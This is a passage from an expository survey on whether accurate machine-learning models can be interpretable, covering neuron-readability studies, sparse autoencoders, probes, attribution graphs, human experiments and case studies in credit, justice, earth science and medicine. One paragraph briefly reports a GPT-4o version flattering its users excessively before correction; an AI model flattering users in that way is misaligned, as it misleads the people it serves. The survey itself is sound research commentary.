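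The 80 percent score came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were among the most and least activating in the whole collection. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. So people had learned what makes a unit respond most strongly but not how it responds to other images. By contrast, anyone who reads the split "income below $30,000" in a decision tree can predict its result for every applicant, including one who earns $29,900.

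### Why the two studies disagree

GoogLeNet came third out of four in the first study, and no model beat it in the second. One reason is that the studies measured different things. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts detected in a layer, while Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated how well people can interpret an average unit. In a hypothetical example, one layer has 250 units, of which 100 each detect a different concept, and another has 2,000 units, of which 300 do. The second layer has the higher count, but a randomly chosen unit detects a concept 40 percent of the time in the first layer and 15 percent in the second. ResNet's last convolutional layer has many more units than AlexNet's, so the count probably favoured ResNet. The number of units can't explain the whole ranking, though, because VGG ranked above GoogLeNet with fewer units in its layer.

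The studies also examined different layers. Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers, where most object detectors are, while Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel sampled layers throughout most of the networks. A unit could fail Bau and colleagues' test because nobody had labelled its concept, whereas people in the other study could recognise a pattern without having a word for it.

Both results are now mainly of historical interest. The four networks in the 2017 ranking are long out of date, and transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many uses. Several later studies have examined the same question using newer models or a larger number of them.

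### Later tests with more models

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the task, because paying people to judge every unit of a large network is impractical. The program compares the two new images with the example images, using a measure of visual similarity trained on human judgements, and estimates the probability of choosing correctly. Its scores for single units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores. In a new experiment with 236 people, the program correctly predicted which units would be easiest and hardest.

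They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. GoogLeNet came first again. This time the more accurate models tended to be harder to read, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in readability between models. The best units were about equally readable in every model, so most of the differences came from the worst ones. As one ResNet-50 trained, its average score jumped in the first pass through the data and then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that a network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

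*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports partly opposite results. It rates a unit as clear if the images that activate it are similar in meaning, and these ratings had a correlation above 0.74 with human judgements. Small, less accurate convolutional networks had less clear units than larger ones, and a ResNet-50 trained for longer had clearer units than the standard version. Vision transformers, however, had less clear units than ResNets. The ratings cover only the layer just before the output, where long training makes units more specific to single classes. This may explain why longer training helped here but hurt in the study of 835 models, which averaged over nearly all layers.

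The newest study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), found a flaw in the two-choice task. It repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the unit does not respond to and eliminating one image. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and the transformer 80 percent, but the transformer ranks higher when measured against these new baselines, at about 27 points above its own compared with about 23 for ResNet-50. The automated score copies the same task, so GoogLeNet's first place may partly reflect the same shortcut.

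Colin and colleagues showed participants examples of what activates a feature, then asked them to click on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. Participants therefore had no wrong image to eliminate. In a second test, they described the feature in words. The results cover 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, which learn from unlabelled or captioned images.

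| Model | Training | Locating the feature (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions (0–1) | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

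Every foundation model did worse than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained with labels. Bau and colleagues found something similar in 2017: versions of AlexNet trained without labels developed few object detectors. This makes sense, because labels push a network towards categories that people already use. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although its features were the hardest to locate, so a feature that seems clear may not be. Some of the image classifiers with readable final layers are built on DINOv2.

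Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, because they found no significant correlation between the two. But with only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. Their correlations between interpretability and accuracy in classification and segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. The data are therefore consistent with no relationship, but also with the moderate negative one found across 835 models. Features that respond to a small, well-defined area of the image tended to be easier to read. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, was among the most capable models and was much easier to read than DINOv2.

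These studies give little reason to expect networks to become readable just by becoming more accurate. They also don't show that accuracy must make networks unreadable, since the number of units, the use of labels and the training objective all seem to affect how readable a network is.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most researchers no longer expect each unit to have a single meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, which also motivated weight-sparse transformers, each concept has its own direction, a particular combination of activations. For example, two units can store three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the first unit has an activation of −1, either the second or the third concept could be present. But if only one concept is present at a time, the activations (−1, 1.74) must represent the second concept at strength 2.

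A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions without knowing the concepts in advance. It learns to copy the activity of one layer. If h is that layer's list of activations, the autoencoder computes

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z is a list of features, usually many times longer than h, and ĥ is the copy. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

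‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with only a few of them. Colin and colleagues used another version, which keeps the largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Their autoencoder described 768 activations with 7,680 possible features, of which at most 38 could be active at one position in an image.

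Training doesn't assign meanings to the autoencoder's features, so people, or more often a language model, look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and propose a name. Wentworth's warning about labels applies here, since a name that fits the strongest examples may not fit the rest. The copy is also imperfect, and whatever it misses stays unexplained. Raising λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but makes the copy less accurate.

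*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that researchers had extracted features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. It also describes problems with the method. Some features never activate, and others are duplicates. A broad feature may split into several narrow ones, or fail to activate in cases that a narrower feature covers, as when a "dog" feature does not activate for poodles. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features. This makes it hard to treat the features as the network's real concepts, because several different lists may describe the same activity about equally well.

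### Comparisons with simple methods

Features found by a sparse autoencoder can have plausible names without being useful. In 2025 several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders do practical tasks better than older, simpler tools.

Many of these tests used linear probes. To build one, a researcher collects texts with and without some property, such as containing a harmful request, records the model's activations for each text, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the property from the activations. A linear probe is therefore a classical model, but its inputs are unnamed, like those of the linear classifier on DINOv3's features. A researcher can also fit the regression to a handful of autoencoder features, which makes it more like a scorecard, with a few named inputs and a weight for each, provided the names are right.

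Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe under conditions that should favour readable features: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The autoencoder features performed better on some data sets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results over choosing among the ordinary methods alone.

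Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result the same year, after trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. A single autoencoder feature could not detect harmful intent adequately, and a probe with about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

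In these direct comparisons, the old tool did at least as well as the new one. The tests also show a small-scale trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, since the probe with 20 named features is easier to read but the one with thousands of unnamed inputs predicts better. However, the linear probe relies on the network's activations, so its success is not evidence that logistic regression could replace the network. The probe also needs labelled examples of something the researcher already has in mind, whereas an autoencoder can turn up features nobody thought to look for.

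Wu and colleagues' *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of steering a language model towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the model's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this comparison was unfair to autoencoders. With their own procedure for choosing and labelling features, autoencoders came close to LoRA, the benchmark's reference method, which trains a small set of additional weights for the task. But their procedure uses supervision in the form of examples of the concept, and one of the main attractions of autoencoders was that they didn't need any. Their result suggests that the useful directions are often among an autoencoder's features, but that the automatic labels pointed people to the wrong ones. They also found that keeping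 very few features active, which makes explanations short, may not be crucial for steering.

Even the gain in readability is uncertain. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their automated score to two kinds of autoencoder on a vision model and found no systematic difference from the model's original units. They call this a first exploratory analysis, so it is weak evidence, but it fits what Arora and colleagues found about language models' neurons.

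### Tracing one answer through a language model

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model reaches its answer to a single prompt, which the names of features don't explain. To build one, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first train a replacement for the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. The replacement resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the output of those parts instead of copying their input. For each prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They remove the weak connections, group similar features and name the groups.

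In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), they traced hidden multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and circuits shared between languages. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" raised the score of "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This experiment is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, which a correlation could not have shown.

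Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even a successful graph describes a single prompt and leaves out whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. It also doesn't explain why the model's attention heads attended to particular tokens. A decision tree with 3,000 leaves gives a complete path for every case, but no such tree can complete the sentence about Dallas.

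Weight-sparse transformers give cleaner circuits, but only for small models trained specially for the purpose. Someone who wants to deploy the most accurate model needs a method that works on a model people already use, as attribution graphs do.

### What a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the effect of internal activity on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the activity is "poised to verbalize". For example, if strengthening a pattern of activity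 raises the score of "spider" later in the text by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 in three contexts, the average effect is 0.4, and "spider" is a reasonable name for the pattern.

An autoencoder feature usually gets its name from the inputs that activate it, but here the name comes from the activity's effect on the output, which makes it more informative about the model's behaviour. However, averaging can hide effects. If a pattern raises a word's score by 0.4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the score every time. The product example for Shapley values is similar.

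Gurnee and colleagues' larger claim is that the patterns their lens identifies play a role in language models similar to that of the global workspace described in a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the scientists who developed the theory, describe these patterns as lying within a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary draws on several rounds of discussion with one of the original paper's authors, and that paper changed partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but Anthropic invited the commentary, and it is not an independent replication.

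For the comparison with older models, how much of a network's processing people can read matters more than whether the network is conscious. If the paper is right, people may be able to read much of the information available to a model for reporting and reasoning, which would be a real advance. But the same account implies that most of the processing lies outside this readable part. A list of the concepts active in a model also doesn't show how the model combines them, whereas a scorecard shows both the inputs and the arithmetic.

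### Must better models be harder to understand?

Some critics of this research think it cannot succeed, because the best models will always be uninterpretable or because faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to use. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, answers them in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without being discouraged, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He says that current methods may fail, but that this is a reason to look for better ones.

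Potts is right that network researchers have advantages that biologists lack. They can record every unit, change any of them and run the same input again. His argument is weaker where it relies on people having designed the networks. Barez and colleagues point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and an explanation has to cover what it learns. The comparison with biology also doesn't settle whether a faithful explanation would be short enough to use, since biologists have learned a great deal about cells without being able to describe one on a page. Potts gives good reasons to think that networks can become better understood, but he neither shows nor claims that they are already as easy to understand as a classical model.

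Potts argues that interpretability research has contributed to better models, and his examples go back to a 2013 method for visualising image networks. On safety, he writes that he still has no success story. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large amounts of adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

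## Experiments with people

Whether people can understand a model depends on the people as well as the model, so researchers have to watch them use it. An experiment can measure at least four things: whether people can predict the model's output, which is close to Lipton's simulatability; whether they notice when the model is wrong; whether they make better decisions with its help; or just whether they feel that they understand it.

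A person can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another. A loan officer who knows a scorecard's point values can predict its output for every applicant, but she might still approve a bad loan if she accepts the 40 points it adds for a steady job that the applicant invented. A colleague who knows nothing about the scorecard might reject the same application because the employer's address looks odd.

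### Visible and hidden models of apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. One version of the model used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and all eight facts about each. The researchers built the two versions to give the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from how much of the model people could see.

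The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one for each of the four presentations and one without a model. After ten practice apartments, they judged 12 new ones. People with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. If someone guesses that the model will predict $1.0 million, sees that it predicts $1.2 million and then estimates $1.1 million, the simulation error is $200,000 and the deviation from the model is $100,000.

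People who saw the two-input model with its weights predicted its output best. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without its weights. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a much larger effect is unlikely. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate on average than people's final estimates. People with any version of the model did better on these apartments than people without one.

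The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced both. The researchers had invented one of them, a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The group without a model came closest to its actual price, followed by people who could not see the weights, people who could, and finally the model itself.

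A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave nearly the same results. In both experiments, people who could see the weights of the eight-input model had the most trouble predicting its output and made the largest errors in their own price estimates.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the weights gave them too much to take in. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant when there was one. These results fit the explanation,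 although none of the experiments measured attention directly.

The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $0.9 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and ends at $1.1 million has moved two thirds of the way. People moved about equally far for the small visible model and the large hidden one. They also moved about equally far when the researchers labelled the hidden model's predictions as those of a human expert.

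These experiments are strong evidence against assuming that people will use a model better if they can see how it works. They are much weaker evidence for deep networks, because the hidden model was also a linear regression and came without a post-hoc explanation. A heat map or a chart of Shapley values would also add information to the screen, and might distract people in the same way. In addition, the participants were laypeople working with one model on one task.

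Visible weights did help the researchers. They designed the unusual apartments after noticing how much the model added for each bathroom, and they write that a black box would have been harder to analyse. A readable model may therefore be a great help to people looking for its faults in advance, even if it doesn't help them judge individual apartments. In a pilot study, people who saw the small visible model also seemed to learn its weights, because their own estimates for new apartments moved closer to its predictions before they saw those predictions. This could help a field worker who has to apply a rule from memory.

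### Comparisons with a random forest

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared different kinds of model on two public-policy tasks. In one, a school wants to identify students who are likely to fail and can tutor up to a quarter of its students. In the other, a county wants to identify houses worth at least $645,000 and can send tax assessors to up to a quarter of all houses. Precision here is the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that a model scores highest.

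| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The participants worked only with the forest, the linear regression and the tree. On the student data, the forest and the linear regression had the same accuracy and precision. Defenders of deep networks ask for nearly this comparison, but with a deep network in place of the forest.

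One survey had 168 participants who worked in education, and the other had 168 in real estate. Each person saw one black box (the forest, with or without a chart of Shapley values) and one readable model (either the formula of the linear regression or the diagram of the tree). Everyone also saw how important each input was to the model overall. For each model, they predicted its output for one case, named its most important input and answered eight questions about how well they understood it.

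On average, people did about equally well with black boxes and readable models on both tasks. They predicted the output of the forest best, without the Shapley chart on the student data and with it on the housing data. They were best at naming the most important input for the linear regression or for the forest with the chart, and worst for the tree. Many chose the input at the top of the tree or one at the end of a branch, even though the information about overall importance showed that a different input mattered most.

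Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works, just as they can operate a television. They also think that the details of a readable model can confuse people. Participants reported being confused in about a third of cases. In the education survey, those who reported confusion were much worse at predicting the model's output, except with the forest without a chart. The paper is inconsistent about whether readable models were more confusing. Its results section reports a significant difference, but its discussion reports none.

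The tasks make the equal scores less surprising. A teacher can guess that a model will flag a student who has failed several classes without knowing anything about the model. This may be why people did so well with a forest that came with no explanation of individual cases. In the apartment experiments, people had to name a price, which is much harder to guess, and seeing the small model's weights helped. The overview had already shown everyone the answer to the question about the most important input. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that some people thought this question was about the single case in front of them.

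The samples were also small for a test of whether two kinds of model are equally easy to understand. Each model in each survey received about 80 answers per task. If 70 percent of 80 answers are right, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 80 percent. Bell and colleagues also suggest that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the easiest to understand. But the forest that people saw was no more precise than the linear regression on the student data, or than the tree on the housing data. XGBoost did clearly better on the housing data, but participants were not asked to explain it.

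*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) gives further evidence that a complete description of a model may not be the most helpful one. People were more likely to understand what they were shown when it was feature importance or a picture of the model's decision boundaries than when it was counterfactuals or the model's full structure. Seeing the full structure first also did not consistently improve their later answers.

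### Ratings by medical students

Charts like DARPA's usually rank linear regression as the easiest model to explain, followed by decision trees, support vector machines, groups of models such as random forests, and finally deep networks. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) tested this order on medical students. They trained all five kinds of model to detect heart disease in a table of 303 patients and brain tumours in 3,762 scans. For each kind, the students saw a picture of how the model had reached particular predictions and rated the explanation on a seven-point scale. The final samples were 100 students for heart disease and 101 for tumours. The deep network came without a post-hoc explanation, and the students did not know how accurate any of the models were.

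The ratings differed from the usual order. Trees and forests received similar ratings, which were the highest. Linear regression and support vector machines received similar ratings below them, and the deep network was in a group of its own. Herm's dissertation describes this as a less gradual trade-off with three groups. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) had already reported a less gradual trade-off using data sets from four other experiments, and found that it varied with the situation.

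The accuracy results fit the earlier evidence about tables and images. On the heart data, the network was right 84.4 percent of the time and the support vector machine 82.3 percent. Only linear regression, at 63.4 percent, was significantly worse than the rest. It may have done badly partly because logistic regression is the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes like this one. On the brain scans, the network was right 89.5 percent of the time and the next best model, the forest, 66.0 percent.

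However, the ratings measure how good an explanation looked, which can be very different from how much it helped. The students rated a forest of 100 trees about as highly as a single tree, although Breiman had given forests an F for interpretability. Herm and colleagues suggest that this was because both pictures showed a tree. On the brain scans, the students still preferred the tree to the linear regression, even though the tree's questions were about single pixels. They had no way of knowing that this tree had learned almost nothing. It was right on 58.0 percent of scans, and always answering "no tumour" would have been right on 55.3 percent.

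In a second experiment, 98 people rated five kinds of post-hoc explanation for the tumour network, including highlighted areas and similar scans. They rated every kind above no explanation. This supports the view that such explanations make networks seem easier to understand, but the participants did not rate a tree or a linear model for comparison.

A ranking of models by "explainability" means little unless it includes the task, as the results for linear regression show. In the apartment experiments, a linear regression with two visible weights was the easiest model to predict. Bell and colleagues' participants were rather poor at predicting linear regression's output but good at naming its most important input. Herm and colleagues' students rated it below a forest of 100 trees. The students also rated decision trees near the top, while Bell and colleagues' participants did worst with trees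 when they had to name the most important input.

### How much accuracy people would give up

People may want a readable model even if it does not improve their decisions. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, asked how much accuracy people would give up for one. Their method pairs a black box with a list of short if-then rules. For each case, the user chooses between the rule's prediction, which comes with a reason, and the black box's prediction, which is unexplained but usually more accurate.

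The difference in accuracy can vary widely between cases. On data about juvenile delinquency, the first rule covered 83.7 percent of cases and was right as often as the black box, 93.3 percent of the time. The last rule covered only 2.6 percent of cases and was right 52.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for the black box. On these figures, using the rules for everyone would lower overall accuracy by about one percentage point, and the whole loss would fall on the roughly one-sixth of cases that the first rule doesn't cover. Using the first rule where it applies and the black box for the remaining cases would lose no accuracy.

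Pan and colleagues surveyed 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business, and excluded ten who failed the check questions. Each person answered 12 questions, each showing a rule and the estimated accuracy of both the rule and the black box. The survey expressed the rule's loss of accuracy as a percentage of the black box's accuracy. If the black box is right on 90 percent of cases, a 4 percent loss means the rule is right on 86.4 percent and makes 136 mistakes in 1,000 cases, compared with the black box's 100.

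About 80 percent of participants accepted accuracy losses of up to 4 percent. At a loss of 5 percent, about another 20 percent switched to the black box. Yet at least 30 percent still chose the rule at a loss of 25 percent, which in the same example would mean 325 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Pan and colleagues conclude that people are strict about accuracy but differ so much that each user should make the choice. Only 18 questions covered the whole range of losses, so a few unconvincing rules may have caused part of the sudden drop in acceptance between 4 and 5 percent.

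These stated preferences do not show that anyone would benefit from the rules. The participants did not have to act on the predictions or bear the consequences of mistakes. Reported attitudes can also differ from behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the small visible model than in the large hidden one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Bell and colleagues also describe a workplace study in which people preferred a system with explanations that made no sense to them over one with no explanations.

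If a readable model does not help people catch errors, accepting a 4 percent loss gives them more mistakes and perhaps a sense of understanding. They may still have good reasons to accept it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that policymakers may want to be sure that a model used in court does not rely on race, and that people may be more willing to adopt a simple model. Every version of their model improved estimates of ordinary prices, so a readable model could do more good than a slightly more accurate one if people refused to use the more accurate one.

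### Fitting a GAM to its user

In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) tried giving each person a GAM to suit them, because people differ so much in what they want from a model. They trained EBMs to predict bike rentals from up to five inputs, such as time, temperature and weekday, producing 92 versions that each explained at least 83 percent of the variation in rentals. Some left out wind speed or the weekday, and some had much finer curves than others. Some had one surface for a pair of inputs, while others had three such surfaces. In some versions, certain curves could only rise or only fall.

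In the study, 108 online participants with at least two years of management experience rated how helpful different versions were. For 53 of them, a program used the ratings to choose which version to show next, trying a wide range at first and then concentrating on the kinds of model the person had rated highly. The other 55 received a randomly chosen version for the final task. Everyone then wrote five insights that could help a bike-rental company, and each insight was scored out of six for being specific, fitting the business context and combining several factors.

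The personalised versions did not lead to better insights. The average score was 1.82 with a personalised version and 1.88 with a random one, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how useful or easy to use they found their models. Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that the versions may have been too similar for the choice to matter, or that personalisation isn't important for these outcomes.

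The evidence that people had distinct preferences is also weaker than it looks. The 53 people with personalised models ended up with 44 different versions, which Rosenberger and colleagues take as a sign that one model does not suit everyone. But 53 random draws from 92 versions would produce about 40 different ones. Better evidence is that people often rated all the versions with a particular setting favourably, or all of them unfavourably. However, if someone saw only a few versions with that setting, even random ratings would often agree.

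Both groups rated their models as very useful, with averages of 5.98 and 5.97, but their insights earned less than a third of the possible points. Most insights only described the plots. The scoring was demanding, so the low scores do not mean that people misread the curves. But in the smaller bike-rental study described earlier, people got most questions about a GAM's plots wrong, so high ratings are not enough to show that people understand the model.

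Rosenberger and colleagues cite two reviews of many studies, neither of which could attribute improvements in people's performance to the explanations they received. They also cite work in which explanations helped after researchers adapted them to the user and the task.

### The missing comparison at equal accuracy

None of these experiments gave people both an interpretable model and an equally accurate deep network with explanations. Bell and colleagues' student task came closest, but it used a random forest instead of a deep network. Herm and colleagues used deep networks but tested the post-hoc explanations separately from the classical models.

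Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' design could be adapted to make the comparison. Researchers could train a GAM and a deep network on the same table, choose cases on which the two make the same prediction, and show some people the GAM's curves and others the network's prediction with Shapley values. Because the predictions would match, any difference in people's performance would come from what they were shown. The study should include cases that both models get wrong, to test whether people notice. It should also ask people to predict how the model's prediction would change if one input changed, for instance if an applicant's income rose. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem suggests that the GAM would have its clearest advantage on this last task.

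## Cases from medicine, credit, justice and earth science

Benchmarks and online experiments leave out much of what happens when an organisation builds a model for a real decision. In several projects, people have built both a readable model and a complex one for the same problem, and what they learned by reading the simpler model sometimes mattered more than the difference in accuracy.

### Loan defaults

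In 2018 FICO, the credit-scoring firm where Hoadley had worked, held a public contest for explainable models of loan defaults. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, with 23 features from each applicant's credit record. The models had to predict whether an applicant would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. FICO also wanted some features to affect the risk in only one direction, so that a worse payment record, for example, could never lower it.

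A team that included Rudin entered a readable model that works in three steps. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) describe it in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*.

1. It divides each feature into intervals and gives each interval a number of points, with more points for more risk. On one feature, an outside estimate of creditworthiness, an applicant below 64 gets 1.799 points, one between 64 and 70 gets 1.017, and one above 80 gets −1.094.
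2. It sorts the features into 10 groups, such as late payments, and adds up the points in each group. A logistic curve turns each total into a risk of default based on that group alone.
3. It takes a weighted sum of the 10 risks and converts it to a final probability.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a small neural network with 10 hidden units, each with a name, at most four features and a calculation that a loan officer could check. Over five random splits of the data, it was about as accurate as the other common methods the team tried. The team suggests that models of this kind may be as accurate as more complex ones if they are designed flexibly and carefully. They had expected to lose little accuracy because FICO's features were already meaningful, so a network would have had few new ones to build.

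The team also summarised the model's behaviour with short rules. For example, the model predicted a high risk for all 700 past applicants whose outside estimate was below 63 and who were using more than 73 percent of their available credit. Each rule holds for every past applicant it covers. By contrast, a lender that blames a refusal on "too many accounts" may have approved someone else with as many. The method for finding these rules works on any model, so it could also produce them for an opaque network. The readable model has the added benefit of letting applicants check their own points.

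### Reoffending

Some US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors, to help decide on bail and parole. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimizes training errors plus a penalty for each rule, and it can prove that no other list has a lower total. On the Broward data, this took less than a minute.

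The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. According to Rudin, the list's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, and more complex machine learning methods are not much more accurate.

People can find objections to the short list within seconds. Among 20-year-olds with no record, it flags men but not women, which many people would consider unfair. It also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. So does COMPAS, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. A long questionnaire leaves more room for mistakes. If clerks enter 1 percent of answers wrongly, about 73 percent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent of forms with three answers.

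However, COMPAS is not a deep network. Rudin points out that experts designed it, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The case is therefore better evidence about secrecy than about complexity. Matching COMPAS's accuracy also shows little if that accuracy is low.

### Aftershocks and Arctic clouds

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a deep network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks would follow large earthquakes. Its inputs were calculated changes in the stress on the surrounding rock. The network had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the traditional stress criterion. The next year Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched it with a two-parameter logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.85.

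Most of the network's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a weak model. But the network was still useful, because DeVries and colleagues found that a few simple measures of the stress change, such as the sum of the sizes of its components, explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. As with Breiman's forest and the hepatitis data, studying an opaque model suggested a simple one.

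Detecting Arctic clouds took more expert work. Clouds and snow look much alike from above, so brightness alone hardly separates them. In 2008 Tao Shi, Bin Yu and colleagues used images from a satellite that photographs each place from several angles. They designed three features: how closely the views from different angles match, how much the brightness varies nearby, and how it changes with the angle. Simple thresholds on these features agreed with expert labels for about 92 percent of pixels, better than the satellite's existing cloud-detection programs. Well-chosen features worked well here, but the study predates the success of deep networks on images, so it doesn't show how a modern network would compare.

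### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. The models predicted each patient's risk of dying, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

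Another method in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules alarmed the researchers because it assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low predicted risk, they would have lost the care that was keeping them alive.

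The researchers could have corrected this in the networks, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they were more worried about similar faults they hadn't found. Pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose to use logistic regression on patients instead. It had learned the same false rule about asthma, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

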